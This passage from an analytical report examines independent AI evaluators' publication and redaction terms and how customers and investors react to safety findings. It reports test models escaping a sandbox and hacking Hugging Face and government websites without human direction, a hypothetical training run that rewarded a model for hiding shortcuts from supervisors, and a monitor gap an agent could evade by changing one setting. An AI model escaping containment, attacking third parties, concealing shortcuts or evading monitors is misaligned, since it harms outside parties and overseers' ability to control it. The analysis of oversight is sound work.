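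The companies' main worry, these people said, was that evaluators working inside one company could take proprietary information to its rivals. The parties discussed having company staff observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures address this worry more directly than control over publication does, since an evaluator who wanted to pass secrets to a competitor would be unlikely to put them in a public report.

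Publication control also reduces the risk that an honest report accidentally reveals something valuable, and it protects the company from embarrassment. Reuters noted that both companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, which gives them equally strong motives to protect their secrets and to avoid bad headlines. The account doesn't establish which motive mattered more.

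Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators. Reuters published its story on 13 October, so the story can't have caused that change, although reporters' questions might have helped.

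Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. Firms that are new to Anthropic's models need its review and sign-off before they publish, until they know the models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

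Anthropic's explanation is plausible because an inexperienced evaluator may well misread a test. But a right to correct errors would solve that problem without letting Anthropic withhold approval. A favourable report from one of these newer firms deserves less weight because Anthropic could have stopped an unfavourable one.

### What the agreements allow

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

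In September, Amodei proposed four kinds of information that a company could redact: security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, and confidential to a third party. The company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the widest category. Anthropic gives information about computing and training as examples, and an evaluator may need both to explain a risk. Illinois law, by contrast, protects trade secrets but not commercial information in general.

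On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Evaluators' own announcements show that the terms vary.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the clearest protection for publishing unfavorable findings. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

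Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab has editorial control and accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one.

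That restriction is more worrying than an ordinary redaction right because it applies to a whole class of models, even when a result would reveal no secret. A company may use its most capable models internally for months before release. If Transluce found that one of them deceived its overseers, the public would not learn of it from the pilot report. The full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

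| Agreement | Can the developer stop the report? | What can it remove? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's published contract terms, 2025 | Yes, by refusing written approval | Any confidential information, including results from unreleased models |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | It could reduce the report to an agreed description of scope and terms | Any non-public information beyond that description |
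| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | No | Narrow categories of sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | No general veto, but it can ask for a delay | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | No general veto, but it can ask for a delay | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |

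In 2025 OpenAI's contracts required its approval for every publication, but a year later its assessors could publish independently. The summer 2026 investigation falls between these two arrangements. OpenAI had very broad redaction rights, but METR and Redwood still published a report that described their methods, their evidence and the significance of the redactions. A company may suppress far less than its contract allows.

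The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for independent evaluators, has published minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues cite it for the view that evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and address any conflicts of interest, and have no significant business relationship with the developer and no pay that depends on their findings. OpenAI's 2025 approval clause and Anthropic's sign-off right over newer firms both fail the condition of full editorial control. The Apollo and Transluce agreements, and METR's with Anthropic, come much closer to meeting it.

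Editorial control is a limited safeguard, though, because a company with redaction rights can still remove much of the evidence from a report the evaluator wrote. The limits on what the company may redact matter at least as much, as does the evaluator's right to tell readers about the redactions. Transluce plans to use the forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions it worked under, including which requests for access OpenAI refused.

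Some arrangements are harder to reconcile with the rule on commercial ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. They can disclose that relationship, but it is hard to call it insignificant. Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

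Publication rights are also worth little if the evaluator can't see enough to reach a conclusion. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that in early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of its assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. A developer that can narrow the scope after signing has less need to redact the findings. But the public knows about this dispute only because Apollo was willing and able to talk about it.

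### When the evidence is also a trade secret

Any redaction policy has to deal with information that can reveal both a risk and a trade secret. Reuters quoted a person with knowledge of past dealings who said this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. The problem will probably grow as evaluators look more closely at how companies train their models, because training methods are among their most valuable assets.

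Suppose an evaluator finds that some tasks in a training run rewarded the model for hiding shortcuts from its supervisors. The draft report includes this finding, the proportion of tasks affected, how those tasks worked, and an engineer's remark that the team had known about the problem for two months.

Under terms like Apollo's, the conclusion should stay in the report, since the developer can't remove it just for being unfavourable. The developer could legitimately remove the description of the tasks, because a competitor might use it to copy the rest of the design. It is harder to decide whether to publish the proportion of tasks affected. The company might call it confidential evidence, but without it readers can't tell whether the fault affected five tasks or a fifth of the training run. A range such as "between 10% and 30% of tasks" would often be a good compromise, because customers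 and regulators would learn a lot about severity while rivals learned almost nothing about how to build a model.

The engineer's remark might matter most to someone suing the company, because it suggests that the company knew about the fault. But Apollo can't publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Such a rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken and may censor themselves if evaluators can quote them. However, the company's lawyers have the strongest reason to refuse attestation when a remark shows that staff knew about a fault. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, which is useful but much less informative than the remark.

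An evaluator who published the remark anyway could be sued for breach of contract and would probably lose access. Charnock and colleagues propose a contractual safe harbour that would protect evaluators from legal action for testing in good faith and for reporting through the agreed process. They also want contracts to preserve whistleblowing rights. These protections would not let evaluators publish confidential material freely, but would make them less likely to soften a finding out of fear.

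### How could readers tell security from reputation?

Readers can't judge a redaction without help from someone who has read the full text. METR has given this help with Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the company's public reasons for them. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on a version of another Anthropic report with five passages that the public could not see, and it tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

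The same method could work when the evaluator writes the report and the developer makes the cuts. The report would mark each cut, name its category, and state whether the cut changes what a reader should conclude. METR's report on internal models at four companies acknowledged removing some context but didn't mark every omission.

However, an evaluator's credibility depends on its independence, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to describe a damaging redaction as minor. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI will still be deciding how much access to grant while Transluce writes its first report. Transluce may still report impartially, but a second evaluator with no pending agreement would be a more convincing judge of the redactions.

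METR found that one of Anthropic's monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting. Once a company has fixed a flaw like that, the details are mostly useful to other developers who might have made the same mistake, rather than to attackers. A redaction made for security should therefore usually have an end date. If the company says it has fixed the flaw but still keeps the passage secret a year later, it should have to explain why, for instance because other systems still share the weakness.

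Readers can also compare the information a company hides with the information it advertises. If a developer publishes that it monitors 95% of agent activity, it can't credibly call that percentage a trade secret when an evaluator measures 60%.

The strongest check would be someone who can read the full report and overrule the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can bring it disputes over redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the foundation's board, so outsiders may doubt that it would insist on publishing something that could seriously damage the company. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators send a government body a largely unredacted report when especially serious concerns remain unresolved, but they expect this to be difficult to arrange while companies can decline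 to be assessed.

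## Do customers and business partners leave after a bad finding?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Few audit findings are likely to bring worse publicity. Yet a slightly larger share of American businesses paid OpenAI in August than in June, and the US government signed a new agreement with the company in September.

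This section rests on incident disclosures, payment and usage data, polls, and studies of other industries that publish inspection results.

### How a finding reaches a business customer

Suppose a bank pays a developer $2 million a year for a model that answers customers' questions. In March 2028 the developer publishes an Illinois audit report describing a material deviation, in which staff skipped a promised risk assessment on an internal model.

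The bank's supplier-risk team might learn of this through a security questionnaire, which large buyers send to suppliers before signing and often every year afterward. The questions are mostly about how the supplier protects the buyer's data. Unless someone has added a question about safety audits, the developer can answer everything truthfully without mentioning the deviation.

If the bank does find out, its lawyers will check the developer's warranties, the contractual promises that certain facts are true. Suppliers commonly warrant that they comply with applicable law. Illinois penalises developers that break their own frameworks, so the bank could argue that the deviation also breached the warranty. The developer would probably reply that the warranty covers only laws governing the service it sells to the bank, and many contracts are worded that way.

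The bank may also have an audit right, which lets it inspect the developer's records or demand reports in confidence. It could use that right to ask for the redacted passages, which the Illinois Act does not entitle customers to see. A small business that accepted the developer's standard online terms would rarely have an audit right.

Ending the contract early is harder because termination clauses usually require a material breach and give the supplier time, often 30 days, to fix it. A developer that completes the missing assessment within that time may keep the contract. The bank is more likely to wait for renewal or, if it pays by usage, to move some of its work to another model. Lost business may therefore appear months later as slower growth rather than as a cancellation.

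Insurers can add pressure when a bank renews its cover. They can ask about its AI suppliers, then raise the price or exclude AI-related claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes research on nuclear operators in which judges, attorneys and insurers said that good governance records can improve access to insurance. That research covers what professionals say they value, and there is no good public evidence that an insurer has changed a frontier developer's terms because of an evaluator's finding.

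Government buyers can set their own contract conditions. Australia's procurement rules require officials to consider a supplier's past performance and behaviour, according to Procurement and Supply's *KPMG scrutiny raises new questions about supplier integrity in government procurement*. In the US, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, has drafted a contract clause for AI. Vendors' objections included the possible exclusion of open-source models and the clause's "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). A similar clause could require suppliers to disclose non-compliance findings.

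Government decisions can also affect companies that don't sell to the government. Mediaweek's *Trump's AI showdown* describes Australian firms wondering whether to remove Anthropic's Claude from their systems after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, because a wider ban might make firms that use Claude unacceptable to US government contractors. Lawyers disputed whether the Pentagon could extend the ban that far. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it refused to loosen restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

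### What people say about AI companies

Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots*, a September 2026 brief from a company that tracks app usage, cites two polls from that year. In a Pew poll, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area. Apptopia doesn't give sample sizes, and neither question measures trust in a particular developer.

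Attitudes like these are a poor guide to behaviour. Apptopia found that daily US users of the leading chatbot apps fell 3.9% from July to August, but the market was still growing year over year, though more slowly each month. Apptopia suggests that some people who dislike AI keep using it because they fear falling behind. This is plausible, but the usage figures don't show why people opened the apps.

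Business surveys have a similar weakness. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries with payment records from Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and expense software. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, while 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for it in September. The two sources cover different populations, and one measures reported use while the other measures payment. Payments are the better measure of whether customers leave, because a manager can report losing trust in a supplier and still renew the contract.

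### What businesses did after the Hugging Face attack

Ramp publishes the share of its US business customers that pay each AI developer. The table combines figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and from Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The June and September figures are the following month's share minus that month's reported change.

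| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | OpenAI's disclosures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 3.1% | |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 4.0% | Attack on Hugging Face |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% | Not reported | |
| September | 40.6% | 43.7% | 4.1% | Possible intrusions into government websites |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 6.3% | Another Australian agency |

OpenAI's share rose by about one percentage point over the period. If one in twenty of its business customers had left in August and nobody had replaced them, its share would have fallen by two points. A mass departure is therefore very unlikely, but a small one is still possible, because losing one customer in a hundred would have lowered the share by only 0.4 points, which new customers could easily have offset.

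OpenAI grew more slowly than Anthropic in July. The attack may have led some businesses to choose Anthropic, but it was disclosed late in the month, and VentureBeat (2026) reported that OpenAI's adoption among Ramp's customers had already fallen 2.9% in April. Anthropic is also an imperfect comparison because it disclosed similar intrusions by its own models.

New models seem to matter more to these buyers. OpenAI's adoption rose 1.5% in August 2025, the month it launched GPT-5, according to Ramp's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* (2025). *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that companies regularly change suppliers when a better model appears. Technical lock-in is therefore a weak explanation for why customers stayed with OpenAI after the attack. More likely, most of them thought the attack didn't affect them or that OpenAI's rivals were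 no safer.

However, Ramp's sample leans towards technology companies and leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A few very large customers could therefore cut their spending sharply without visibly changing the share of businesses that pay.

The spending data don't show such a cut, but they are hard to interpret. Among the top 1% of spenders, median monthly AI spending per employee across all suppliers fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Ramp says the likely causes were summer holidays and falling prices. By October the median had reached $10,200. Businesses' spending on OpenAI's tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, grew 2.1% that month, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's.

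Customers may respond more to risks that affect them directly. Kitson reports Kharazian's view that sales had been held back by the high cost of Anthropic's Fable model and its strict data storage terms, which told users that Anthropic would keep their data for 30 days. This is one economist's explanation, and Anthropic's overall adoption kept rising. But it makes sense that a bank would care more about where its data goes than about whether a developer completed a catastrophic risk assessment, because leaving the developer would protect the bank's data but do almost nothing to protect it from a catastrophe that the developer's models might cause.

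### Consumers can leave quickly, but rarely over safety

The clearest consumer reaction in 2026 followed OpenAI's announcement on 28 February of a deal with the US Department of War. Using data from the analytics company Sensor Tower, Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app that day were roughly four times the previous day's level. Claude, whose developer had refused such a deal, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Many angry people wrote one-star reviews of ChatGPT, but few users had left. Its daily US user count was only about 2% below the previous week's level.

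People who try a rival chatbot often keep using their old one. Apptopia measured how long people spent in chatbot apps for 30 days before and after they downloaded a competitor. In almost every pairing, they spent more time in the old app after the download. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

There is less evidence about other developers. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages praising Hitler. Its mobile usage rose by nearly 40% that month, according to the venture capital firm a16z, helped by a new model and animated companions. The bad publicity may have driven away some users, but the new features attracted more. Grok's daily US users fell 28.2% between April and June 2026, but Apptopia doesn't link the drop to any safety finding.

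Meta's AI app grew slowly after June 2025, when users discovered that some of their posts were appearing in a public feed. The app had launched only weeks earlier, so there was hardly any earlier growth to compare this with. By August 2026 it had become the second most used chatbot app in the US. There are no good data comparing Google before and after a safety finding.

### Government buyers and partners

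The US government had several chances to step back from OpenAI after the attack but kept working with it. In early August, weeks after the attack, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to federal agencies. One of those models had taken part in the attack, as Kelley (2026) noted in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. On 10 September the GSA announced a new 27-month agreement with OpenAI at discounted prices. The old agreement was due to expire at the end of the month, according to Will (2026) in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, so officials could have let it lapse.

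This is better evidence than the Ramp data in one respect, because it records a large buyer's decision at renewal. But it is unclear whether the GSA knew about a breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal when it signed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI did not disclose that its models might also have targeted government websites until 25 September, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*. Pay-by-usage terms also let agencies reduce their spending later without cancelling.

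Australia's government was a victim, and it responded mainly as a regulator. Information Age lists a taskforce, a rapid review and new momentum for AI safety legislation in 2027. The government also ordered departments to check their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). It had little business to withdraw, since the two contracts that Startup Daily (2025) described were worth $50,000 and $25,000. Both were for about a year, so the first would have ended on its original terms before the breach became public.

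One business partner, Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for the full records of what its agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The request shows what an injured partner may seek, but we can infer little from it about partners that suffered no harm.

Other companies used the attack to argue for open models, which customers can download and run themselves. Nvidia led dozens of firms in forming an alliance to build open-source security tools, though many members already had commercial reasons to promote open models before the attack. PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026) presented the incident as a reason for banks to take notice. The share of AI-buying businesses paying for platforms that offer open models rose only slightly,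 from 6.1% in July to 6.4% in August, and Ramp notes that these platforms also sell access to closed models.

### Customers' reactions in other industries

The best-known study of published inspections is about restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection scores and tax records to compare restaurants before and after the change, making use of differences in when cities within the county adopted the rule. They estimated that an A grade raised revenue by about 5.7%, while a C lowered it by about 1%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later showed that the study's other famous result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, disappeared when they used better data. Their criticism does not directly undermine the revenue estimate.

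The revenue result would carry over to AI only if buyers saw a simple grade when they made a purchase, with every developer graded on the same scale. The Illinois audits won't provide one. Diners also avoid a C-grade restaurant for their own safety, because they could get food poisoning there, whereas most of a catastrophic AI risk falls on people who never bought the product.

New York State publishes hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, studied these reports from 1991 to 1999 and found that hospitals with unusually high death rates lost about 10% of their bypass patients in the first year. Wang and colleagues (2011) found a weaker response in Pennsylvania, where poorly rated surgeons lost patients but hospitals of every rating kept theirs. An equivalent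 AI measure would have to adjust for how capable a model is and what people use it for. Buyers would also need an acceptable alternative to switch to, which they probably have for common tasks such as drafting text, but less often for work that only the most capable models can do.

Customers are surprisingly tolerant of data breaches. In a 2015 RAND survey of about 2,000 US adults, only 11% of those who had received notice of a breach said they had stopped dealing with the company. The survey relied on people's memories, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) used purchase records from one retailer and found that affected customers spent less after a breach, although some moved their purchases to parts of the business that the breach had not touched. For AI developers, these results apply best to incidents that expose customers' own data. Most of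 OpenAI's customers lost nothing in the Hugging Face attack, so they had less reason to leave than the people in either study.

The closest comparison is probably financial auditing, where businesses choose among a few large suppliers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects US audit firms and publishes part of what it finds. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies did not seem to find these reports useful for judging audit quality. One likely reason is that the board keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Heavily redacted AI audits could have little effect on customers' choices for the same reason.

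Audit firms did lose business after more pointed findings. Abbott, Gunny and Zhang (2013) found that clients of small audit firms were more likely to switch after a report showed that their auditor had missed accounting errors. In 2007 the board publicly censured Deloitte, one of the four largest firms. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015) found that over the next three years Deloitte kept and attracted fewer clients than the other large firms, and its fees grew more slowly.

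If AI buyers behave similarly, a routine list of weaknesses will have little effect, but a developer might lose substantial business after an official sanction. Buyers would need close substitutes, as Deloitte's clients had in three similar firms, and a finding clear enough to explain to their own boards.

### Can scrutiny and visible repair win customers?

Like Charnock and colleagues, Kierans and colleagues expect responsible developers to benefit from opening their safety practices to scrutiny.

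The restaurant study gives this some support, since A grades raised revenue by more than C grades reduced it. The Pennsylvania hospital study is evidence against it, because highly rated surgeons and hospitals gained no patients. In the RAND survey, 77% of people notified of a breach were highly satisfied with the company's response, but this doesn't show that the response kept them as customers, since people who never considered leaving would also be easy to satisfy.

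OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, and its business share held steady. This doesn't show whether the investigation helped, because there was no visible fall for it to reverse and customers might have stayed without it.

OpenAI's conduct in Australia shows how a slow response can undermine efforts to repair the damage. After documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI waited almost a month to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and staff did not notice the message until the next day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised, promised stronger safeguards and conceded that it should have responded better. Four days later it revealed a hack of another Australian agency. No published figures show whether Australian customers left.

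Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence that a visible position can attract consumers. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day. Its share of daily US chatbot users grew from 1.3% in December to 16.6% by July, then slipped to 14.4% in August, though better products surely account for some of the growth. The users drawn by the refusal were rewarding a political stance that anyone could understand, which is much easier to advertise than a favourable audit.

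How buyers react also depends on whether they trust the evaluator. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that industry sceptics object to METR as an outside evaluator because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. A customer who shares that suspicion may discount a favourable METR report on Anthropic but still believe an unfavourable one.

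## How do investors respond, and when do they sue?

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in the future, so it can fall within minutes of a bad finding, before any customer leaves. Investors can also sue if the finding shows the company misled them. Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks and OpenAI's don't trade publicly, so this section relies mostly on securities filings, court decisions and research on public companies in other industries.

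### How a finding could lower a company's value

The Illinois fines are too small to change a large developer's valuation much. Damages could be far higher, but only if claimants win.

A delayed product would cost more than a fine. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month. Suppose the company had to hold back a model for a month to complete a missing safety test, and the model would have brought in a tenth of the company's monthly revenue. The delay would cost about $560 million, or less if customers spent some of that money on its older models.

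A finding could also lead investors to demand a higher return for holding a riskier company. In the simplest valuation formula, a company is worth next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. With a required return of 10% and growth of 6%, investors pay 25 times cash flow. If a finding raises the required return to just 10.1%, they pay about 24.4 times, and a company worth $900 billion loses about $22 billion. Fast-growing companies are especially sensitive to such changes because most of their value comes from profits far in the future.

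Investors find it harder to price doubt about management. If executives said they tested every model and an auditor shows they didn't, investors may wonder whether to believe those executives about security or revenue.

### How an event study works

Researchers measure these reactions with an event study, which estimates how far a share price moved beyond what the market's movement would predict:

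abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Researchers usually estimate a share's expected return from how strongly it moved with the market over 100 or more earlier trading days.

Suppose a developer's shares fall 5% on the day an audit report comes out, while the market falls 3%. In the past, the shares have moved 1.4 times as far as the market, so their expected return is 1.4 × −3% = −4.2%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, or −5% − (−4.2%) = −0.8%. Most of the 5% fall would therefore have happened without the report.

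Even the remaining 0.8% could be due to chance. If the share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, a one-day fall has to exceed roughly 4.9% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a study of 330 companies, unrelated news mostly cancels out, so an average fall of less than half a percent can be significant. Brav and Heaton (2015), in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, warn that courts can wrongly treat one company's insignificant result as proof that the news had no effect.

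The method also needs news that investors did not already have, on a day without other important news about the company.

### What AI developers' share prices show so far

No published event study appears to isolate investors' reaction to a safety finding about a frontier developer. The nearest thing to a test came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when trading opened. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that investors reward caution.

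The 7% is a raw movement, and Anthropic had traded for only six days, too few to estimate how the share normally behaves. It had listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that the first-day gain came as US indexes hit seven-month lows. The next morning the shares fell 6% before the market opened, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), so a 7% movement was not unusual for this share.

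The announcement may not have been entirely new, either. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), published on the day of the listing. If this was the same delay, investors learned little more than its length. Nolan also describes weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have moved the price in either direction.

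OpenAI is harder to study because it is still private, so it had no public share price to fall when it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, says OpenAI has since delayed the listing, probably until 2027.

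Private investors set a price only when they negotiate a new funding round, months after the news and with much else to consider. They can also respond to bad news without changing the headline valuation, by demanding better terms such as a right to get their money back before other shareholders.

The share prices of OpenAI's backers are a poor guide to how investors respond to audit findings about OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025. If it still held that much, a 5% fall in OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would cost Microsoft about $11.5 billion. That is about 0.4% of Microsoft's $3 trillion value, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes. Alphabet's share price is a poor guide to findings about Google's AI for the same reason, since Alphabet earns most of its money from other products. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed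 in June, but its share price also reflects the value of its rockets and satellites.

### What happened to other companies

Research on internal controls probably offers the closest parallel to safety audits. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US public companies must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw in these controls serious enough that a significant error in their accounts could go undetected. Section 302 covers disclosures by management, while section 404 also requires an auditor's opinion at larger companies.

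*Internal Control Weaknesses and Information Uncertainty* (Beneish, Billings and Hodder, 2008) studied 330 companies that disclosed weaknesses under section 302 and 383 that did so under section 404. The section 302 disclosures, made by management, produced an average abnormal return of −1.8%. The fall was 1.1% for larger companies and 4.2% for smaller ones, perhaps because investors already knew more about the larger ones. The section 404 disclosures, which auditors had checked, produced no noticeable reaction.

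This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes audits will lead investors to discipline AI developers. Frontier developers are large, and journalists and evaluators watch them closely. By the time an Illinois auditor describes a weakness, METR or the company may already have published it.

The same study estimated that the required return on the section 302 companies' shares rose by 0.68 percentage points. If that rise were permanent, the valuation formula above would imply a fall in share price of more than 14%, but the actual fall was 1.8%. Investors probably expected most of the effect to fade, or the estimate was too high. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2009) found that the required return changed by between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points after auditors confirmed that controls had improved or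 worsened. A company can therefore win back investors by fixing the fault and having an auditor confirm it.

Investors react much more strongly to deception. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that US regulators pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002, and estimated that the companies' reputational losses were more than 7.5 times their legal penalties.

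Investors' reactions also depend on who was harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied sanctions by the UK's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange. Firms lost nearly nine times the amount of their fines in market value, on average, when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but their share prices did not fall when it had hurt third parties. Similarly, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that firms that committed environmental violations lost only about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties.

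On this evidence, investors would largely ignore a company's failure to assess catastrophic risk, which mostly threatens third parties, unless that failure exposed the company to heavy legal costs or showed that management had lied. But the studies don't cover harms large enough to threaten the company itself, and investors might take a finding about such harms more seriously.

Data breaches follow the same pattern. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms*, found an average abnormal fall in share price of about 1% when attackers took customers' financial information, and little effect otherwise. Some companies lost much more. The credit-reporting company Equifax lost about 35% of its market value in the six trading days after it disclosed a breach in September 2017, and its shares took about two years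 to recover.

Adverse inspection findings often come too late to move a company's share price. Boeing's shares fell 8% on the first trading day after a panel blew out of one of its 737 MAX aircraft in January 2024. Investors had already seen the most alarming evidence when the Federal Aviation Administration announced two months later that its audit had found Boeing breaking quality-control rules.

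Dee, Lulseged and Zhang (2011) found that the shares of Deloitte's clients fell abnormally after inspectors censured the audit firm in 2007. If investors lost faith in an AI evaluator, they might likewise lower their valuations of developers that had relied on its favourable reports.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Before selling shares to the US public, a company must publish a prospectus that describes its business and its main risks. Anthropic's prospectus puts unusual emphasis on risk. Its risk factors section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

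Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's warnings to investors include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. The warning about measuring alignment bears directly on audits, since an evaluator would face the same difficulty.

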